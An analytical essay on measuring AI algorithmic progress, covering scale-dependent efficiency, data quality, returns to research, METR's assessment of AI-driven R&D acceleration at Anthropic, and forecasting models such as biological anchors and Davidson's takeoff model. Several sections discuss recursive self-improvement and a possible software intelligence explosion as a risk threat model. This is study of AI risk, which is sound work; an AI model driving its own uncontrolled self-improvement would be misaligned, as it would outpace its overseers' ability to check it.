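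If gains do grow with scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts recipe every year and only makes the training runs bigger. Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute, but the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, which means zero progress. A forecaster who measured efficiency against the LSTM would project continued algorithmic progress, even though all of the measured growth came from larger training runs.

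Holding compute fixed removes this effect. Forethought calculates, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, that efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155x if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, so it gives little basis for forecasting progress in a year without a comparable invention.

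### When better data counts as an algorithm

Training compute depends on the number of tokens in the training text, but not on the text's quality. If a developer replaces raw web pages with carefully selected ones and reaches the same score with a third of the compute, growth accounting counts this as a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. The two are hard to separate anyway, because developers often choose text with a trained classifier, and one could reasonably credit the improvement to either.

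The share of gains credited to data also depends on how performance is measured. Loss on ordinary web text does not capture much of the benefit of better data, because a model trained on carefully chosen text may be no better at predicting an average web page. Benchmark scores do reflect better data, especially if developers chose the data with those benchmarks in mind. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset and measured loss, so data could not contribute to the gains they measured.

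Epoch AI doubts that changes to the networks alone explain the high estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 model came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer recipe should be about a million times more efficient. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and other refinements, but the two networks don't look that different. Beren Millidge credits better data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He suspects that Meta's older Llama 2 would easily beat Alibaba's newer Qwen3 at skills nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or predicting internet spam. He thinks developers have mostly redirected training towards things people care about.

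Millidge also points to spending on labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he thinks most of that came from large AI developers. But he had little information on how fast this spending was growing, and the amount alone doesn't measure how much the data improved the models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this more directly. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They then trained models on every combination of recipe and dataset, with runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for some combinations. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given level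 of performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing data and model together gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x were independent, they would multiply to 44x, so they overlap considerably. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because separate effects of data and model explain 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in scores need not multiply in compute. The share of progress due to data therefore depends partly on how one divides the overlap.

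Patel and Han's 1.57x is also well below the 3x in Ho's 2024 study. They suggest that some improvements only help at larger scales or with longer texts, and that harder benchmarks would give different results. They also think many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they kept very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets a similarly low figure of about 1.6x a year with both data and model size held fixed, but that excludes the data improvements that account for most of Patel and Han's result.

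Careful selection of text probably helps small models more than large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can tolerate it, and strict filtering forces developers to repeat the remaining text many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, until training on all the text worked best. Most of Patel and Han's datasets are also selections from the same web archive, so developers cannot keep improving them indefinitely. But Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that AI researchers could easily automate this kind of work by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results.

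### What returns to research measure

An accurate rate of past progress still isn't enough for a forecast, because the number of researchers and experiments has grown too. Economists handle this with a ratio called returns to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research inputs double. If efficiency doubles once, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. If efficiency grows 3x a year while research inputs grow 2.5x, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2.

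Forecasters use r to judge whether AI that does its own research could cause a software intelligence explosion. Suppose efficiency is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research done so far, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then allows roughly twice as much research per month, so R grows at a rate proportional to R^r. Each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 15% more if r is 0.8. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

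Epoch AI sees two errors in those estimates, which work in opposite directions. One is that some estimates assume efficiency grew 3x a year, while Ho now thinks 10x is closer. Epoch AI says correcting this would raise r several-fold. By its own definition of r, the increase would be only about 2.1-fold (ln 10 divided by ln 3), but that would still lift an r of 0.6 above the threshold.

The second error is to give researchers credit for gains that came from larger training runs. Training compute would stay roughly constant during an intelligence explosion, so scale-dependent algorithms would save less than they did when compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated researchers might make a great leap in algorithms, but capability would stop rising at that limit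 until developers had built more hardware. (There are other reasons to expect a low r. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find ideas in AI research probably getting harder to find.)

### How large the correction is

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates r but thinks the effect is small. He explains with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP:

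apparent gain = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3x

This includes the benefit of using the new algorithms at a larger scale. To remove it, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this smaller model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

gain at fixed compute = (2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5x

The correction to r depends on the ratio of the logarithms, and ln 2.5 is about three-quarters of ln 3.3. An apparent r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, still well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Since published estimates are close to 1, a correction of this size could change the forecast.

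Davidson expects a smaller bias mainly because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The bias comes from growth in compute between the old algorithms and the new ones, and compute grows little over a short interval. If the same year's progress is spread evenly over four quarters and the company measures each quarter separately, the correction to r shrinks from 24% to about 7%. In contrast, a study that compares a 2023 transformer with an LSTM attributes years of growth in compute to algorithms. Gundlach's large effect and Davidson's small one are therefore compatible.

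Even frequent measurement doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Forethought suggests that larger training runs make new algorithms easier to discover, because some improvements are barely noticeable in small experiments but obvious in large ones. Researchers might therefore find fewer improvements with fixed compute, and retraining the 2026 model at the 2025 scale would not reveal this. But the 2026 algorithms were chosen to work well at the 2026 scale, and researchers who knew that compute would stay fixed might have looked for different improvements and gained more than 2.5x. Forethought adds that each range of compute may have its own stock of useful algorithms, so past gains are a poor guide to how many remain to be found at today's scale.

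Progress that comes from data may be less affected. Epoch AI raises the possibility that automated researchers could keep improving models without larger training runs by building better reinforcement learning tasks. It is unclear how much models would improve this way, and the benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he does not rule one out.

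Davidson's conclusion also depends on a guess that companies' rumoured efficiency gains of 10x a year come from the first of his two calculations, which uses the larger model. Outsiders cannot do the second calculation, because it requires training a model with a company's newest recipe at last year's scale. He asks AI companies to publish the results.

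## Evidence from inside AI companies on what drives the gains

Davidson's fixed-compute calculation needs records that companies keep private. METR saw many of Anthropic's in 2026, when its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. METR released the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on their own staff's work, but those figures show which tasks AI can do and provide little evidence of how much faster the next model arrives.

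### What METR saw, and what it could publish

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints METR's list of the data, which includes scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

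In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it too. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do.

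| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index has grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 | Scores of released models, but not those of unreleased ones |
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast | Only the part that rests on the index |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Very little, since the compute records are internal |
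| AI causes most of the current acceleration | Very little, since Anthropic removed METR's main reasons |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Very little, since Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks |

METR's staff disagreed among themselves even with access to the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine evidence that could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Most people on the project settled on a doubling, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

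### Where the 1.9x comes from

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. As thezvi notes, one could still argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which was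 roughly Todd's view in the spring. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend, though nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4x. METR suggests that the 1.4x figure may arise either because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

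METR lists other reasons its estimate might be too high. AECI consists mainly of tasks with easily verified answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated changes in real-world impact.

These details matter because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also be plausibly due to AI, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. (She works at METR but did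 not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

In August, Anthropic publicly estimated the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The baseline is a bigger problem. If progress was slow from 2023 to 2025, twice that rate may be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

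### How much METR credits to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This weakens Todd's suggestion that Mythos's jump may have come from one unusually large run. Larger runs still contributed to progress, as they had before October 2025.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without it. At the ends of METR's range for the total speedup, 1.3x and 3x, the pace without AI would be about 1.06x and 1.4x.

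The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the year as a whole. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. For example, if AI's share rose steadily from 20% to 80% over twelve months (invented figures), its average share would be 50%. Someone explaining the whole year's gain could then credit AI with much less than someone explaining the current pace, even if both agreed on the facts.

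Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's own measure of automation is consistent with this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to sort its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. Claude did none of the measured work without a person involved. This is good evidence that AI's role grew over those months, but Claude could take over most of a task without the task getting done much faster.

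### Cotra's inference from the result to its cause

Cotra works backwards from the doubling and estimates that AI must be speeding up researchers by about 10x.

She starts with effective compute. Research staff raise it mainly through algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra growth. Let m be the factor by which efficiency growth must speed up to double overall progress:

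log(compute growth) + m · log(efficiency growth) = 2 · [log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth)]

m = 2 + log(compute growth) / log(efficiency growth)

If compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 10x, as Ho recently guessed, m is 2.6. If they grew equally fast, m would be 3. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

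Better algorithms also take more than researchers' time, because researchers have to test their ideas. The computing power they use for experiments is called R&D compute, as distinct from the compute in the final training run. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two inputs roughly equal weight:

pace of efficiency gains ∝ labour^0.5 × R&D compute^0.5

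If R&D compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4x to 9x. The labour required depends heavily on the weights. To make efficiency improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 6.3-fold with equal weights, 4.6-fold if labour's weight is 0.6, and 9.9-fold if it is 0.4.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so the faster they progress, the sooner the work gets harder. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this. Sustaining a faster pace requires faster growth in research inputs, but human staff numbers are not growing much faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it has reached about 10x.

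She gives no calculation for that guess in her main text, but a simple one can reproduce it. If research inputs had to grow 2.5x a year to sustain the old pace, they would have to grow 2.5², or 6.25x, a year to double it. After six months they would be √2.5, or about 1.6, times their old path, on top of the initial jump. Because labour has only half the weight, making up that difference with labour alone takes the square of √2.5, or 2.5x, which raises the original 4x to 10x.

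At the upper end of her range, however, the same calculation gives a figure far beyond anything the staff claim. If efficiency has been improving three times as fast for six months, 9x becomes 56x. At least one assumption would then have to be wrong. The full acceleration might be more recent, returns might fall more slowly than assumed, or R&D compute might have grown faster than usual.

The next table shows how much the result depends on METR's estimate of overall progress. It assumes that compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and it leaves out diminishing returns.

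| Overall progress compared with the old pace | Efficiency growth compared with the old pace | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

The first and last rows are both within the range that would not surprise METR, so I read Cotra's 10x, which she calls very uncertain, as more an illustration than a measurement. But the direction of the inference is sound. If AI's help to researchers explains most of the doubling, and researchers' time is only one of several inputs, the effect on that input must be larger than the effect on the whole.

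### What staff report about their own speed

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. Cotra thinks the 12x figure is surprisingly close to her 10x.

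The two may measure different things. Cotra's 10x describes a researcher who does everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. By this definition, a programmer who produces twelve times as much code but spends the same hours in meetings has sped up by much less than twelve times. When Anthropic reported a 4x gain from Mythos, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company was getting 4x in the serial sense.

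METR has direct evidence that people misjudge such effects. In an early 2025 trial, it had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the programmers thought AI had raised their productivity by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. They had overstated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.4 (1.20 × 1.19). Dividing 12 by 1.4 would still leave more than 8, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as AI improves. The tools of 2026 are also far better than those in the trial, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate AI's current effect.

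METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. It had been just as sceptical of a survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic's February risk report used staff answers to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

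Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was as useful and concise as before. For example, if code had half the weight in research output and the other inputs stayed the same, eight times as much code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI used twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code would be fourfold and output would double. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

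The 12x is also hard to match to the measured acceleration because of timing. Staff gave that figure in October, for the newest model, but the models that raised AECI over the previous year came from research done with weaker assistants, including Mythos 5, which staff put at about 6x. If the October reports were accurate, much of the benefit should appear in models that Anthropic had not yet trained.

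### How the same results support a smaller share for AI

The formula with labour and compute also weakens Cotra's case, because it implies a large speed-up in labour only if R&D compute stayed on its old path. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether it did, since a company can enlarge its experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. If efficiency is improving 2.5 times as fast as before and labour and compute have equal weights, the speed-up in labour multiplied by the ratio of R&D compute to what it would have been on its old path must equal 2.5², or 6.25.

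| R&D compute compared with its old path | Labour speed-up needed | Labour's share of the acceleration, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3x | 100% |
| 1.5x | 4.2x | 78% |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 50% |
| 4x | 1.6x | 24% |

All four rows produce the same acceleration in efficiency. If R&D compute were more than 2.5 times what it would have been on its old path, AI's share would fall below half even if AI caused the whole speed-up in labour. Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to make extra spending on experiments a serious possibility, but determining which row is correct would require the company's records.

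Estimates of AI's share can also differ because some measure its share of the growth in research inputs and others its share of the acceleration in progress. In a hypothetical year, R&D compute triples, staff grow by half and AI makes each researcher four times as productive. With equal weights on labour and compute, AI supplies 48% of the growth in research inputs, compute 38% and extra staff 14%. But if compute and staff had grown at the same rates in earlier years, when falling returns offset the benefit, they cannot explain why progress got faster. AI then accounts for all of the acceleration, even though it supplied less than half of the growth in inputs. METR's 80% is a share of the acceleration, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates of AI's share of input growth.

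Even with full records, the line between AI labour and compute would be partly a matter of convention. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. These agents all run on chips, so doubling their number could be recorded as more AI labour or as more spending on compute. A forecaster needs to know whether the gain came from a better model or from more copies, because the number of copies depends on the supply of chips.

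Catching up is another possible cause, and Naam attributes part of Anthropic's gain to it. A company that starts behind can adopt methods its rivals have already shown to work, and so improve faster than the field for a while. METR's 1.4x for all developers' models fits this explanation. If 1.4x were the better guide, the extra pace would be 0.4 instead of 0.9, and the table of labour speed-ups shows that researchers would need to work about 3 times as fast instead of 8. Gains from catching up should also fade once Anthropic has caught up. But AI may have helped Anthropic catch up, so some of this gain may still be due to AI.

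METR saw staff numbers, compute and spending on agents together, so I give its 80% estimate more weight than an outsider's split based on the formula alone. It is still a judgement. Publishing the growth of R&D compute before and after October 2025 would narrow the possibilities considerably. A randomised trial inside the company, with some teams required to use last year's models, would be even more informative about labour.

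### Whether anything is about to slow it down

METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, R&D compute and data, and saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Because it saw no strongly diminishing returns either, it thinks there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. Estimates of the amount of public text are consistent with no data shortage before late 2027, since their median date for using it all is 2028.

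METR isn't confident in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it may have missed important ones. The finding also covers only a year, and it is about whether progress can continue, which requires less than speeding up does. By Cotra's reasoning, even keeping the present pace requires AI to help researchers more and more. A company could therefore have enough chips and text and still slow down if each new model helped its researchers only a little more than the last.

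## Models that project AI progress from its causes

METR looked only 12 months ahead. To forecast further, researchers build causal models with three parts. They estimate how much effective compute some capability requires, project how fast effective compute will grow, and work out when it will reach the requirement. If R is the requirement, C the effective compute of today's largest training run and g the factor by which it grows each year, then:

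years to wait = log(R/C) / log(g)

If the requirement (R) is 10³⁰ FLOP, the current run (C) is 10²⁶ FLOP and growth (g) is 10x a year, the wait is four years. At 4x a year, it is 6.6 years. Forecasters can measure C and g at least roughly, but they have to estimate R for something nobody has built, and the models differ mostly in how they estimate it.

### Estimates from the brain

Kurzweil based his 1999 forecast of human-level AI on the brain's computing power. Erdil reports that he put this at about 10¹⁶ operations a second and used Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to arrive at 2029. Ten H100 chips can already perform that many operations, so the date now depends on how long the software takes, which Moore's law can't predict. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method and got very different dates. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures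 Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. At one extreme she used the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and at the other all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and used scaling laws to work out how much training it would need. Her median was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency from past data, but used her own judgement to weight the estimates. Her median date for transformative AI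 was about 2050.

Much of that long wait came from projecting slow growth in effective compute. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Getting from there to 10³⁵ by 2050 requires effective compute to grow only 2.4x a year. If it grows 10x a year, roughly the recent pace, it reaches 10³⁵ in about 2032. At that pace, making the requirement a thousand times larger would add only three years. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think the bar for transformative AI was lower.

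The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no help in estimating the amount the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting bounds than for finding an exact date. That is a fair defence of the evolution anchor as a generous upper limit, but it gives less support to the 2050 median, which depends on the middle anchors being about right. Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with earlier dates as well as later ones, since an algorithm unlike the brain's could need much less compute as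 well as more.

### Searching for a better learning algorithm

Erdil makes the algorithm an explicit part of the calculation. He argues that four things would be enough to match a person at any mental task:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run the system
- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, which is 10¹⁵ a second for the billion or so seconds a person lives before turning 30
- as much data as a person takes in over that time
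- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

The algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome. Finding it by evolutionary search must take much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, because thermodynamics limits how much useful computation could have happened during evolution. In early 2025, Erdil thought that for most tasks developers could already supply everything except the algorithm.

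He then assumes that the search is equally likely to end in any tenfold step between the compute developers have already spent and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If the total spent rises a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those steps:

chance of success = 3 / (log₁₀(upper limit) − log₁₀(compute spent so far))

| Compute spent so far (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) | Tenfold steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
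| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 15 | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 19 | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴¹ | 11 | 27% |
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ | 6 | 50% |

Erdil halves his 20% to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He puts past compute use between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, so the 20% uses the top of his range. The bottom of that range now looks too low, since single training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 ran for a year at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

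The upper limit matters more than the starting point. The 10⁴⁵ limit comes from physics, so it is a ceiling on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what it did use. Unlike evolution, researchers also don't search blindly. The third row uses Cotra's figure for evolution, and the fourth supposes that researchers are 100,000 times more efficient than that. The data don't favour any of these limits or show that the steps should be equally likely. Erdil himself expects the true chance to be higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

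### Turning a scaling law into a requirement

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, takes its requirement from a scaling law instead of the brain. It asks how much compute would produce a model whose writing a judge could not tell from an expert's. Reducible loss makes this calculable, because it is the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives against the model having written it. An ideal judge who wants odds of ten to one needs evidence of ln 10, or 2.3, so:

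tokens the ideal judge must read = 2.3 / reducible loss

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because AI that could write them convincingly would probably be transformative. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a human judge should have to read between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens before telling the AI's writing from a human's, with a midpoint of about 21,000. It also guesses that people need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge would need about 400. For an ideal judge to need that many, the model must have a reducible loss of 0.0058, and Hoffmann's published formula gives about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP as the least compute that would achieve this.

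Only the scaling law in this calculation comes from experiments. Both figures for the judge come from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch calls the 53 perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The result is also very sensitive to it, because with Hoffmann's exponents the compute required grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the number of tokens the ideal judge reads. Lowering it from the top of its likely range (290) to the bottom (about 10) raises the compute required by nearly ten orders of magnitude, or about a decade of growth at 10x a year.

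The compute estimate also depends on the scaling law's constants. With the corrected Chinchilla formula, reaching the same reducible loss takes only 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 300 times less. Even then, the model would train on about 10¹⁶ tokens, more than 25 times the effective stock of public text, so nobody could train it this way without much better algorithms.

The result, 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is meant as an upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating researchers' text so closely. Epoch AI therefore lowers the estimate to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is five-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the time (about 10²⁵ FLOP) to the upper bound. It then projects spending, chips and algorithms, and gets a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. The 80% interval runs from 2025 to 2084, and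 Epoch AI says these outputs are not its overall view. One reason for caution is that a convincing paper can report experiments that nobody ran.

### When AI speeds up its own development

All these models treat growth in the inputs as given. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI gradually takes over the research that improves AI. He took the compute requirement for full automation from Cotra's anchors and estimated that automating 20% of work would require one to nine orders of magnitude less, most likely about four. As AI advances from 20% to full automation, it does more of the research on software and chips, which speeds up the remaining progress. Davidson expected the move from 20% to 100% to take about three years.

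One of his examples shows why it could be so fast. If 20,000 researchers now need two years to double software efficiency, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can do the job. An AI trained with 10³² FLOP over four months might need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to run, so a tenth of the training hardware could run 100 million copies. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks.

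The copies would also need chips for experiments. Davidson represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which a number ρ sets how well one input can replace another. With equal weights on labour and compute:

research output = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

| ρ | Output with 100x labour, same compute | Output with unlimited labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Cobb-Douglas case) | 10x | no limit |
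| −0.15 | 6.8x | about 100x |
| −0.5 | 3.3x | 4x |

Davidson set ρ to −0.5, based on similar cases elsewhere in the economy, while the AI Futures model uses −0.15. The choice makes little difference while AI's help is modest, but it can determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure ρ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for experiments getting larger as the leading models grew.

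Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. The past growth of compute and spending is measured, but the total requirement and the size of the gap are judgements. The requirement strongly affects when AI arrives, and the gap affects how quickly the last stage goes. The measured inputs also matter a great deal. AI Futures Project reports that the model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster compute growth and algorithmic progress since then.

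### The AI Futures model and its critics

AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The model behind the scenario projected METR's time horizon forward until it reached a level that the forecasters equated with a superhuman programmer. In the model's "superexponential" version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

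In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticised this curve at length. It reaches infinity at a fixed date, almost regardless of the starting point. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. An AI with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 34 months, and one with a one-second horizon takes only 11 months longer. With a constant five-month doubling time, the weaker AI would take almost five years longer. The curve therefore makes present abilities nearly irrelevant to the date, and titotal thought the forecasters had little evidence for it.

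AI Futures Project still defends the curve's shape by arguing that AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, an argument Kwa also finds good. But the horizon may shoot up because of how METR defines it, in which case the curve wouldn't show whether AI itself is improving faster. AI Futures Project did concede that the old model had other faults. It ignored how software improvements get harder to find, left out compute for experiments, and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. With the central settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the replacement model moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman programmer from January 2027 to December 2031.

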